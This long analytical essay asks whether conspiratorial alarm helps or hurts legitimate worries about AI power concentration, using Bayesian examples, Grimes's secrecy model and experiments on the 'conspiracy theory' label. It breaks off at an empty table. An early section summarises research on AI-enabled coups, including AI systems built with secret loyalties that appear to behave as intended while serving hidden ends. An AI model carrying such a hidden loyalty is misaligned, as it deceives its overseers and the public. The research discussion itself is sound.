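# Does conspiratorial alarm help or discredit legitimate worries about AI power concentration?

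## The question and what counts as conspiratorial alarm

AI power concentration is a large shift of economic, political or military power to the few people, companies or states that control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Academics, civil-liberties lawyers, opponents of monopoly and some AI companies warn about it, and much of what they cite is public, including statutes, contracts and court rulings. Other warnings allege secret plans or predict the outcome with more certainty than anyone can have. It is unclear how these warnings affect the more careful ones. They might make careful warnings easier to dismiss, but they might also attract news coverage that gives careful warnings a hearing.

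### The worries themselves

The most dramatic worry is a coup, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Seizing a state has always taken many people, such as soldiers to follow orders and clerks to keep offices running, and any of them may refuse. In *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that AI systems could replace these people. A government might train military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law. A developer might build in a secret loyalty, so that a system appears to behave as intended while serving someone else's ends. Or a group far ahead in hacking might take over many military systems at once. But Hadshar calls extreme concentration "not a foregone conclusion", notes that mature democracies almost never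 suffer coups, and lists ways the danger might not materialise, for instance if competition keeps strong models in many hands.

Companies can dominate a market without using force. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that a handful of firms own the data, computing infrastructure and money that large-scale AI requires, and can use them to edge out rivals or buy them. The institute points out that the established giants back even the firms that had looked like challengers. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. The US government has already proved in court an older part of the complaint, that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising.

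Surveillance is another concern. In a February 2026 public statement about his company's dealings with the US Department of War, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and do it for everybody at once. Amodei had a commercial and legal stake in the argument, but Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) described the same lack of federal limits. It also reported that the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, does not explicitly rule out this use of purchased data.

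The slowest worry is that ordinary people will lose their leverage over the state. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If AI does most of the work, the state's revenue comes from taxing AI profits. If AI runs the police and the army, no soldiers are left who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue while giving voters less and less influence. The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on its people. Kulveit and colleagues say that this loss of influence could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", because each firm and government would hand work to AI as its competitors did the same.

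Some worries about AI and power involve a conspiracy, such as a coup that relies on secret loyalties, and others involve none. Whether a warning is a conspiracy theory and whether it deserves attention are separate questions.

### What a conspiracy theory is

A conspiracy theory explains events as the result of powerful people secretly coordinating for harmful ends, and it may be true or false. Benjamin Dow, a management scholar who studies belief in such theories, uses nearly the same definition in *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* (The Skeptic, 2026) and says that they are "not inherently false".

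The definition has a history in philosophy. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, required little more than a small group secretly bringing something about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* entry points out that this would cover even a surprise party, so the definition must also require harmful ends. It does not require the theory to be false, so Watergate fits. So does the story of Guy Fawkes and the gunpowder beneath the House of Lords, the opening example in *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, a philosophical article that favors a more critical definition.

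Most people don't use the phrase this way. Napolitano and Reuter, in *What is a Conspiracy Theory?* (a different work with the same title), ran five studies of the ordinary concept and found that the phrase has a purely descriptive sense, but that people usually use it to mark a claim as poorly founded, and often as an insult. Philosophers still disagree about whether conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion from the start. In the study of AI and power, though, using the insulting sense would mean dismissing a real abuse as a "mere conspiracy theory" until someone proved it.

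Real ones do occur. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a mathematical model of how secrets leak, and took its numbers from three scandals that insiders exposed. They were the US National Security Agency's mass collection of internet data, the Tuskegee study (in which the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis) and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a secret has come out after *t* years is

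L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

where *N* is the number of people who know and *p* is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year. The FBI case, with at most 500 people over six years, yields a *p* of about 0.000245. At that rate 500 people have an even chance of keeping a secret for six years. Put ten people into the same formula and the chance of exposure drops to about 1.5 percent.

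Grimes wanted to show that enormous plots, such as a faked moon landing, would have been exposed long ago. The calculation is less reassuring about an AI-enabled coup, because the worry is that a handful of people could do what used to take thousands. "Too many people would have to know" is therefore a weaker reply here, though it is a good one to most grand conspiracy theories. The estimate of *p* also comes only from secrets that got out, so it probably overstates how likely secrets are to leak. None of this is evidence that such a plot exists, but the size of an alleged conspiracy can't settle the matter, and anyone who alleges one needs other evidence.

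### Exaggerating a danger and alleging a plot

A documented concern is a warning whose factual claims other people can check against records, testimony, law or observed conduct. Those claims can still be wrong. Conspiratorial alarm is a warning that asserts a secret plot, or certainty about one, that the evidence offered does not support. An allegation that later turns out to be true was still conspiratorial alarm if the person who made it had no evidence for it at the time.

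An unsupported plot allegation differs from exaggeration, which means overstating how likely or how large a danger is. Better figures can correct an exaggeration, but they may not refute a claim about what particular people secretly intend. Dow criticizes believers who reinterpret contrary evidence as further proof of the plot. A plot allegation also accuses somebody, which exaggeration need not do. A warning can have either fault, both, or neither.

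An example that is neither conspiratorial nor alarmist is the brief that the ACLU (2026), an American civil-liberties group, filed with the Center for Democracy and Technology in Anthropic's case before a federal appeals court. It describes the data that the Department of War and other agencies collect, what AI tools can do with that data, and where existing law falls short. The government's lawyers can contest each of these points, and a judge can check them.

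Respectable sources sometimes exaggerate the danger without alleging a conspiracy. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for "token taxes" on AI, repeats the worry about lost leverage and supports it with the example of oil states. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty". This is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. The paper would have a better argument if it said, accurately, that citizens of the Gulf monarchies can be comfortable and still have very little say in government.

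The clearest recent case of someone alleging a plot without exaggerating a danger comes from the other side of the AI debate. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, claimed "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers of local protests were proxies for the Chinese government (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*). He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit. O'Leary didn't forecast a catastrophe; the fault in his claim was the unsupported allegation of secret foreign control. The broader suspicion of Chinese involvement has some basis. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) found little direct evidence that China pays local activists, but reported that OpenAI had banned a cluster of probably Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to produce material against data centres.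 That small operation doesn't show that the Utah protesters were paid. President Trump has made a broader allegation of the same kind, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Altoona Mirror, 2026, *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’*).

Dow gives an example with both faults. Some people believe that AI companies are developing the technology to eliminate jobs, so that citizens will depend on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Fear of losing work to AI is reasonable, but they take it to its extreme and then claim that this secret purpose is the only reason anyone builds AI.

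Tone is a poor guide to whether a warning is conspiratorial. An 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar opens with a future in which "a small group of oligarchs" settles American foreign policy "behind the scenes" while voters enjoy their new wealth. Out of context, that would pass for a conspiracy theory, but it is a scenario about what could happen and contains no accusation against any living person.

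The opposite mistake is to treat a plain fact as a sign of paranoia. *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming*, a 2023 commentary from the American think tank RAND, foresaw that AI would attract such theories and recommended "counternarratives" to meet them. It suggested replacing the narrative about private control of AI with one in which AI, like the personal computer, opens up access to information. But private companies do control the leading AI systems, so an official who took this advice would be contradicting a documented concern in order to head off a false one.

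### What alarm could do to the sober warnings

Conspiratorial alarm may discredit legitimate worries by association. People may stop believing a sound warning because it resembles an unsound one or shares supporters with it. Richards describes something similar in the fight over data centres, where dissent "becomes easier to dismiss" once somebody has tied it to a foreign power. If so, people who see a sound warning next to a wild one should believe it less than people who see it alone.

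Alarm may also make people pay less attention. After enough warnings that come to nothing, people may respond less to the next one, however good it is; researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It depends on how many warnings have failed, not on whether they resemble each other, so the damage should grow with each failure. Alarm can also draw attention to the wrong subject. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued this in *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023), urging readers not to let "apocalyptic prognostications overwhelm us" and crowd out harms already under way and the need to limit corporate power. They also wrote that a civilisation is big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time, which, if true, means the crowding-out is avoidable.

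Alarm could also help by bringing a neglected subject to people who would never read a court brief. It may also make moderate critics look reasonable by comparison. This would be a favourable case of what scholars of social movements call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members raise or lower support for its moderates. Some philosophers go further and say that conspiracy theories serve the public by raising questions about the conduct of the powerful. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* describes that view but rejects it, arguing that it plays down the harm done by such theories, especially antisemitic ones.

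Another possibility is that alarm has little effect either way. People may judge a warning about AI by their party, their job or their opinion of technology companies, and conspiratorial stories may mostly reach those who already believe them. This is hard to establish, because a study too small to detect an effect will also find none. More than one possibility could also hold at once, since the same allegation could persuade a crowd but put off a legislator.

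### Belief, trust, support and policy

The answer depends largely on which of three outcomes is measured: belief in the danger, trust in the person warning, or support for oversight. Belief in the danger means thinking that AI could concentrate power in the way described. A listener can decide that a campaigner is a crank and still suspect that the campaigner has a point. Somebody who fears AI in the hands of a few may not support oversight, because they may fear the regulator just as much. An unfounded plot story could raise support for oversight while lowering trust in everybody who argues for it, so the conclusion of a study that measured only one of these effects would depend on which one it measured.

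Actual policy can differ from all of these. Fortune (2026) reported in May on an executive order that would have set up voluntary vetting of AI models. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support, and much of Trump's own political movement wanted AI regulated. Then David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against the order, and Trump backed off. In this case a business magazine identified by name a few rich men who had changed national policy on AI.

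## How false accusations could weaken or strengthen true ones

Suppose people think there is a 5 percent chance that a company or agency is hiding a serious abuse, and then someone raises the alarm. They should become much more confident that the abuse is real if the source rarely raises false alarms, but barely change their minds if it raises the alarm about nearly everything. The difference is in the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if the abuse is real than if it isn't.

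### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. The figures in this example are made up to show the pattern.

A careful source raises the alarm in 60 percent of real cases and in 6 percent of cases where there is no abuse, a likelihood ratio of 10. If 50 of 1,000 suspicions are real, the source raises 30 correct alarms and 57 false ones. An alarm from this source therefore increases the probability of abuse from 5 percent to about 34 percent (30 of 87).

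A careless source raises the alarm in 80 percent of real cases and 40 percent of false ones. Its ratio is 2, so its alarm raises belief only to about 10 percent. It catches more real abuses than the careful source does, 40 out of 50, but it also raises 380 false alarms.

If listeners can't tell the sources apart and know only that the two kinds are equally common, they can expect an alarm in 70 percent of real cases and 23 percent of false ones, the averages of the two sources' rates. An alarm is then about three times as likely in a real case as in a false one, so it raises their belief that the case is real to only 14 percent. The careful source loses more than half its power to persuade even though it makes no more mistakes than before, and people believe the careless source slightly more than they should.

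Then a document turns up, perhaps an internal memo, that is 100 times more likely to exist if the abuse is real.

| Who raised the alarm | Likelihood ratio of the alarm | Belief after the alarm | Belief after the document too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source, document only | – | 5% | 84% |
| Careless source | 2 | 10% | 91% |
| Either one, and listeners can't tell which | about 3 | 14% | 94% |
| Careful source | 10 | 34% | 98% |

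Confusing the two sources lowers belief in the careful one by about 20 percentage points before the document appears, and by about 4 points afterwards. Association hurts the careful source most when there is little evidence and the sources look alike.

Even with weak evidence, such as a second-hand account from a former employee with a likelihood ratio of 3, an alarm raises belief to 61 percent if it comes from the careful source, but only to 32 percent if it comes from the unidentified one. An editor who prints only what is more likely true than false would run the first story and drop the second. Even if only one source in ten is careless, an alarm alone raises belief to 26 percent instead of 34 when nobody can tell which source that is.

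If listeners can tell the sources apart, and both sources raise the alarm without one copying the other, their ratios multiply to 20 and belief rises to 51 percent. So a wild accusation gives those listeners no reason to believe a sound one less, unless it reveals something about the source of the sound one, such as that the same people checked the facts for both.

False accusations weaken true ones when listeners judge each warning by the record of everyone who seems to belong to the same group. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, quotes the philosophers Juha Räikkä and Lee Basham, who worry that bizarre theories "may spoil the whole" and lead people to reject better-evidenced claims of conspiracy. That is a guess about psychology, which the arithmetic can't confirm because the arithmetic describes what listeners ought to believe, and real listeners may overreact or not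 react at all.

If the guess is right, false accusations should hurt some worries about AI and power more than others. The complaint that Google held illegal monopolies can survive being associated with them because it has court rulings behind it. The worry about secret loyalties in military AI should be much more vulnerable, since it rests mostly on reasoning about what could happen.

### Alarms that lead to evidence

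In the example, the document simply turns up. In practice, somebody usually has to look for it, and an alarm can prompt them to look, so an accusation with only a 10 percent chance of being true may still be worth investigating.

The usual comparison, made in *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2020), is with a smoke detector. People put up with some false alarms because sleeping through a fire is so much worse, and how many they should accept depends on how harmful each kind of error is. By the same reasoning, an inquiry that would reliably find any abuse is worth holding when the chance of abuse, multiplied by the harm the inquiry would prevent, exceeds the inquiry's cost. The harm has to be a little over ten times the cost after the careless alarm, while three times is enough after the careful one. If the alleged abuse is a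 plan to seize a state, the harm is easily large enough in both cases, so a loss of credibility that would ruin a newspaper story might not matter to the decision to investigate.

That reasoning works for one alarm at a time, but investigators have limited resources. In the example, following up every alarm from the careless source takes 420 inquiries to find 40 abuses, while following up every alarm from the careful source takes 87 inquiries to find 30. Enough careless alarms will exhaust investigators' resources, even without people's measured tendency to stop responding to false alarms, which is discussed later.

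An inquiry that finds nothing also affects whether people believe later alarms. If an inquiry that would uncover a real abuse 80 percent of the time finds nothing after the careless alarm, belief should fall from 10 percent to about 2 percent, below where it began. A later alarm from the careful source would then raise it to only 17 percent. This is fair if the inquiry looked for the abuse that the careful source has in mind. If it looked for a secret cabal and the real problem was a badly drafted surveillance law, its failure is almost no evidence about the law, but the public may well conclude that investigators looked into the matter and found nothing.

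In Watergate, an early suspicion led to proof. Dentith suggests that many journalists probably took Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein's 1972 reporting on the break-in for a poorly evidenced conspiracy theory. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that even the revelations of their secret informant, Deep Throat, could not have brought down President Nixon without the White House tapes. People could easily have dismissed the alarm too soon, but it isn't a good example of a careless alarm doing good, because Woodward and Bernstein were reporting what they had found.

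### What the accused can gain

An organisation that really is hiding an abuse would prefer listeners to be at 14 percent rather than 34. It can make a careful source harder to pick out by spreading false accusations that resemble the true one, or by quietly helping people who already make them, though it can't easily make the source itself less careful. Once someone disproves a false accusation, the reputation of the whole pool of accusers falls. American officials did plant myths about UFOs, an episode in the history of nuclear secrecy.

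Keeley gives a general reason to take this possibility seriously. He points out that a physicist studying neutrinos doesn't have to worry that they are trying to mislead her, but people investigating a conspiracy face opponents who may hide evidence and put out false information. Nixon tried to divert the investigators, and so did Oliver North, the White House aide at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and sent money to Nicaraguan rebels. Neither Keeley's argument nor the arithmetic shows how often accused parties add false accusations against themselves, which is much stranger than hiding evidence.

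Planting false accusations is also risky. More accusations may prompt the inquiry the organisation wants to avoid, and if someone traces the false ones back to it, the planting becomes evidence of guilt. The tactic makes most sense for an organisation that controls the relevant documents and expects no one to force their release. Innocent organisations have no use for the tactic, but they attract wild accusations too, so the existence of such accusations doesn't indicate whether the accused is guilty. Anyone who says the accused planted them is alleging another secret plot and needs separate evidence for it.

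Calling a documented allegation a conspiracy theory is an easier way to get a similar result. Pigden's *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom* gives the example of Tony Blair, who as British prime minister used the phrase in 2005 to dismiss a report that President Bush had considered bombing the broadcaster al-Jazeera. The report came from a leaked memo, and the government was prosecuting the people who had leaked it. On Pigden's reading, Blair avoided a direct denial, which might have been a lie, by inviting listeners to rely on a general rule that such theories aren't worth discussing.

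### Suspecting the whole class or judging each case

Philosophers have debated that rule since the 1990s. Particularists hold that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, while generalists think conspiracy theories as a class deserve suspicion before anyone examines a particular one. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) defends a moderate generalism but describes particularism as the dominant view among philosophers.

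Keeley concluded that no test separates bad conspiracy theories from good ones. The bad ones contradict an official account, allege wicked intentions and connect events that seem unrelated, but so do the true accounts of Watergate and Iran-Contra. He did think that a theory can become less credible over time. His example is the claim that federal firearms agents knew beforehand about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The FBI investigated and reported nothing of the kind, so believers had to suppose that the FBI was part of the conspiracy, and then that the reporters who hadn't broken the story were too. To keep believing, people have to distrust every institution that could have checked the claim. Dentith objects that Keeley was writing only four years after the bombing, and that a theory can seem less credible simply because nobody has found the evidence yet.

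Pigden uses history to argue for particularism. Coups are hard to stage without conspiring, and most political assassins and corrupt officials also keep their plans secret. Anyone who refused on principle to believe conspiracy theories would have to reject a good deal of well-established history, and refusing to investigate them would help conspirators.

The best reply is that this refutes a position hardly anyone holds. Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, accepts that people conspire all the time. He reserves "conspiracy theory" for an allegation of conspiracy that contradicts the consensus of the relevant experts, meaning people with the credentials and positions to know. The standard account of the September 11 attacks involves a conspiracy by al-Qaeda, but it isn't a conspiracy theory in his sense. He argues that theories that do contradict the experts have a dreadful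 record. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, people linked it to Hillary Clinton. When Donald Trump gave his farewell address in front of 17 flags, QAnon followers took it as a signal, because Q is the 17th letter of the alphabet. In Harris's view, a handful of theories that turned out to be true can't outweigh thousands like these, so a new one should start with a low probability. He adds that fitting the evidence does little to support a conspiracy theory, since believers can make almost any theory fit by treating the experts who reject it as part of the plot.

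Harris would start the worked example from a lower figure, such as 0.5 percent instead of 5. The careful source's alarm would then raise belief to only about 5 percent, but the alarm and the document together would still raise it to 83 percent. A generalist and a particularist will therefore hold fairly similar beliefs once there is strong evidence, but will still disagree widely when all they have is somebody's word.

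In a conference talk, Dentith and Pigden (2026) answered that generalism can't be both true and useful to people who want to dismiss conspiracy theories. They argued that it doesn't justify dismissing anybody if it only means starting with a low probability that evidence can overturn, and that any version that does justify dismissal is false. I think Harris's argument about track records survives this objection, and he says himself that people can investigate a theory while doubting it. But the step from "probably false" to "not worth checking" doesn't follow, because whether a theory is worth checking depends on the stakes.

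Harris's reliance on experts is harder to apply to AI, because many of the people who know most about the leading systems work for the companies that build them. His general answer to unreliable authorities is to improve how people become authorities. His definition of a conspiracy theory excludes allegations of conspiracy on which experts are divided, so his argument gives no reason to distrust those allegations.

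Particularism is hard to practice because nobody has time to judge every case. Dentith admits this and lists features that justify a weak suspicion. A theory may have lasted for years without gaining support, be fantastical, or resemble a story that investigators have already discredited, or its supposed conspirators may have had much to gain by talking and none did. For Dentith, these features only help to decide what to investigate first. But most people never investigate, so they treat a weak suspicion as a verdict. Suspicion based on resemblance also discredits true claims by association, because a true claim that sounds like an old false one is investigated last.

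Some philosophers have looked for a middle position between the two camps. Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, directs suspicion only at theories with certain bad features. Dentith (2023), in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, treats the generalists' complaints as useful guidelines for judging particular cases. Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, argue that much of the quarrel has been verbal, because each side is right under its own definition of "conspiracy theory", but they defend a definition that favours generalism.

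### How long a secret lasts

People often doubt conspiracy claims as a class because they think somebody would have talked. Grimes quantified this argument with a model in which everyone who knows the secret is equally likely to reveal it in any given year, and one leak is enough to expose it. The main calculations also assume that the number of people who know stays the same.

Grimes estimated the yearly chance that any one person would leak a secret by assuming that each of his three exposed scandals had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the National Security Agency, he counted all 30,000 employees as keepers of a secret that lasted about six years, and got a chance of roughly 4 in a million. He used this figure throughout because it was the lowest of his three estimates and so favored the conspirators. Even at that rate, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000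 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure in under four years.

The model has an odd ceiling. Its formula never allows more than one expected leak a year, so a secret shared by everyone on Earth would still take three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. It also had an outright mistake. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, noticed that when conspirators died off, Grimes's curves showed the chance of past exposure going down, as if a secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year:

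L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

The only new term is *N(s)*, the number of people who know the secret at time *s*. If that number is constant, the formula gives the same answer as before, so the results for the moon landing and similar theories still hold.

The headcounts are a bigger problem. Hagen argues that a few hundred people, not 411,000, might have been in a position to expose a moon hoax. Grimes could answer that he overcounted in the real scandals too, which made the people involved seem less likely to leak than they were. The two errors cancel only if the share of staff who know the secret is the same in the real cases as in the imagined ones, and nobody knows whether it is.

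Hagen also objects to the treatment of the Tuskegee study. Grimes dated the secret from 1947, when doctors withheld penicillin, although they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Hagen thinks this alone invalidates the analysis, since by Grimes's own count 6,700 people then kept a secret for 40 years. That overstates the problem, because putting 40 years into the formula cuts the estimated chance of a leak by a bit more than a third, and the moon hoax would last four and a half years instead of under four. Hagen's better objection is that the Tuskegee doctors published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly an ordinary secret.

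The model gives almost no guidance for small groups. Robbins points out that the data include no conspiracies of ten or twenty people. By Grimes's generous estimate, 125 people could keep a secret for a century with less than a 5 percent chance of exposure. With his highest estimate, from the FBI scandal, the same formula puts their chance of exposure at about 95 percent. For ten people over fifty years, the chance ranges from 0.2 to 12 percent, depending on which estimate is used. Grimes himself thought that conspiracies which stay secret probably do so because few people know, rather than because their members are unusually discreet.

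The weakest assumption may be that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen describes how Peter Buxtun, the health official who exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, had tried several times before. Another group, which included a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial about the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. In 2006, Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the National Security Agency's access to the company's network, years before Edward Snowden produced documents. When a leak comes without proof, listeners who can't tell the leaker from a crank will give it the 14 percent of the worked example, not the 34. Careless accusations can therefore help keep a real secret hidden even after someone tries to reveal it.

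## Experiments on the label "conspiracy theory" and on people who spread such theories

When Tony Blair called the al-Jazeera report a conspiracy theory, he presumably expected people to take it less seriously. Officials have also used the phrase against critics of the National Security Agency, and President Trump has used similar language about worries over AI. Psychologists have tested whether the label has this effect by giving people the same claim with and without it. The label hardly changes what people believe. But people think less of someone who spreads a conspiracy theory, so making an allegation can make people trust the speaker less even when the label itself does no harm.

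### The label and belief in the claim

Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016) reported what he believed were the first experiments on whether the label "conspiracy theory" affects belief. He expected the label to lower it. In his first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely 20 claims were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen were general suspicions, for instance that the government allows or commits terrorism on its own soil and disguises its part in it. Five described things that powerful Americans really had done, such as mind-control experiments on citizens without their consent. Wood called each claim a "conspiracy theory" for 67 participants and an "idea" for the other 83. Average belief in the general suspicions was 2.46 in both groups. The true claims averaged 3.34 when called conspiracy theories and 3.23 when called ideas, a difference opposite to the one he expected and small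 enough to be chance.

People may already have made up their minds about such claims, so Wood's second experiment used an invented scandal. He showed 802 Americans a made-up news story in which Canada's governing Conservatives denied misusing public money to pay for their re-election campaign. The text was the same in every version, but the headline used either "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations". Readers rated from 1 to 7 how likely, plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering the accusations were. The average rating was 4.81 with the "Conspiracy Theories" headline and 4.89 with the "Corruption Allegations" headline.

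That is a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The data are consistent with a drop of up to about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. Readers prone to conspiracy beliefs reacted to the label no differently from the rest, and leaving out the 156 people who failed a question about the story's content barely changed the results.

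To explain the result, Wood suggested that films and television have made conspiracies somewhat glamorous, and that politicians have used the phrase about so many ordinary suspicions that it may have lost its negative force. He also noted that the study may be flawed because its participants probably leaned left and the accused party was on the right, so they may have had little wish to dismiss the story. The label might work better when it gives people an excuse to ignore an accusation against their own side.

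Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated his first experiment with 170 Americans and more questions. They asked participants whether they agreed with each claim and whether other people would take it seriously, dismiss it or ridicule anyone who believed it. Of the 14 comparisons between the two groups, one barely reached statistical significance, about what chance alone would produce.

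In a memory check, 43 participants misremembered what the study had called the claims. Of these, 42 had read "ideas" but recalled "conspiracy theories", so many people apparently supply the label themselves. That could hide a real effect, because both groups would then have the label in mind. The groups still didn't differ when the researchers excluded these 43 people, but the remaining 127 were too few to reveal a small effect, and the split between groups was no longer purely random.

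The team's other three studies looked at whether disbelief leads to the label:

- In Study 2, 199 students at a British university rated a list of conspiracy claims. The less they agreed with a claim, the readier they were to call it a conspiracy theory, but only slightly. The correlations were −0.17 for general suspicions and −0.22 for specific stories, so belief accounted for 3 to 5 percent of the differences in labelling.
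- In Study 3, 150 Americans read pairs of claims, one more plausible than the other. One pair said that the US government deliberately caused the September 11 attacks and that it deliberately caused the 2004 Asian tsunami. Participants were more willing to call the less plausible claims conspiracy theories, and plausibility accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in labelling.
- In Study 4, 151 Americans read only the more plausible claims or only the less plausible ones, so that nobody could guess the purpose by comparing them. One group read that North Korea had hijacked the missing Malaysian airliner MH370, and the other that a black hole had consumed it. Plausibility accounted for 16 percent of the variation in calling the claim a conspiracy theory and 24 percent in calling its believers conspiracy theorists.

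Douglas and colleagues conclude that people call a claim a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it, more than they disbelieve it because of the label. The evidence that disbelief leads to the label is fairly good, although people might apply it to the claim that a black hole swallowed an airliner because that is closer to the popular picture of a conspiracy theory, rather than because they disbelieve it. The evidence that the label doesn't cause disbelief consists of failures to find an effect. These failures are still some evidence because, as the team points out, short experiments have found that another label, "fake news", changes how true people think a story is.

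### The case that the label does matter

Dentith, Husting and Orr (2023), in *Does the Phrase “Conspiracy Theory” Matter?*, objected that scholars were citing Wood as if he had settled the question. Their main complaint is that he measured only belief. In a parliament or a newsroom, the phrase can lower a speaker's standing or keep other people quiet without changing anybody's mind. They also thought his test was weak. American readers saw the phrase once, in a story about a foreign scandal in which they had no stake, and Wood didn't vary who used it or in what tone. (They place the phrase midway through his article. It was in the headline, where readers were more likely to notice it.)

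They then asked 1,000 American adults about the assassination of President Kennedy. Each person saw one of three statements and rated from 0 to 10 how sure they were that it was true. The plain version said that people other than Lee Harvey Oswald were involved. A sympathetic version said that the "conspiracy theory", in quotation marks, was justified. A dismissive version called the belief "unjustified" and "just another conspiracy theory". The researchers reversed the scores for the dismissive version, so that a high number always meant belief in a plot.

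Average belief was 6.25 with the plain wording, 6.22 with the sympathetic wording and 4.79 with the dismissive wording. Of those who saw the plain version, 48 percent strongly believed in a plot, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the dismissive one. The difference between the plain and dismissive averages is about half a standard deviation, several times larger than any difference Wood found.

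The reversed scoring is a problem because people answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Agreement with the plain version counted as belief in a plot, while agreement with the dismissive version counted as disbelief. If this tendency raised every answer by about three-quarters of a point, it would produce the whole gap even if the label had no effect. The question also came last in a long survey, and a believer who skimmed the dismissive statement and marked it true would have counted as a disbeliever. Readers also saw the word "unjustified", which is already a judgment, before they reached the label. Dentith and colleagues acknowledge that the wordings differ in other ways and that they can't be certain why people answered as they did.

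Dentith and colleagues say that simply attaching the label had no demonstrable effect, which is also what Wood found. They differ over contemptuous dismissal, where somebody calls a claim "just" a conspiracy theory, and the Kennedy experiment can't separate the effect of contempt from that of the other changes in wording. Douglas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the label might also work when a trusted member of one's own side uses it, or after years of repetition.

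Prims (2024), in *Call it a conspiracy*, cites an analysis of British parliamentary debates by McKenzie-McHarg and Fredheim, which found that members repeated a claim less after another member called it a conspiracy theory. A legislator could stop raising a worry about AI for the same reason and still believe it. An anonymous online survey would miss this effect because it doesn't measure what people will say in public.

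### How people judge the speaker

Wood suspected that conspiracy theorists might have a worse reputation than their theories, because fiction usually portrays them as paranoid and unbalanced. People do expect disapproval for sharing such theories. Lantian, Muller and colleagues (2018) had French internet users write a text that either endorsed or criticised conspiracy theories about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Those who wrote an endorsement were more afraid of social exclusion, partly because they expected others to think badly of them. A second study, in which participants imagined defending such theories, had the same result. But the researchers told participants which side to take, so the experiments show what people expect to happen to believers. Committed believers may feel differently.

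Green, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues (2023), in *Making an impression*, found a similar expectation in the United States. They asked 354 people to rate, from 1 to 9, how true it was that official accounts of events very often hide the truth. People who answered for themselves averaged 5.08. Those told to answer like someone trying to seem well adjusted, perhaps to get out of a psychiatric institution, averaged 3.56. Those told to answer like someone feigning serious psychological problems, perhaps to escape a criminal charge, averaged 6.99. If people also lower their ratings in real surveys to look sensible, those surveys undercount the people who distrust official accounts.

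Three further experiments tested whether sharing a conspiracy theory harms the speaker. Participants read part of a campaign speech by an invented politician. In one version, the politician claimed that a "deep state" of bureaucrats and intelligence staff controls all national policy behind the scenes, and in the other, the politician said there was no evidence for this.

Green, Toribio-Flórez and Douglas (2023), in *Impressions of science and healthcare professionals who share anti-science conspiracy theories*, applied the same method to other professions. An unnamed scientist either called global warming a myth that researchers protect for money or affirmed the evidence for it. An unnamed doctor said either that drug companies were covering up the dangers of mRNA vaccines, which include some Covid-19 vaccines, or that there was no evidence of such dangers.

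The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The first number in each cell is for the speaker who rejected the conspiracy theory, and the second is for the speaker who shared it.

| Speaker and participants | Trustworthy | Competent (politician) or intelligent (others) | Outsider | Would support, or follow advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
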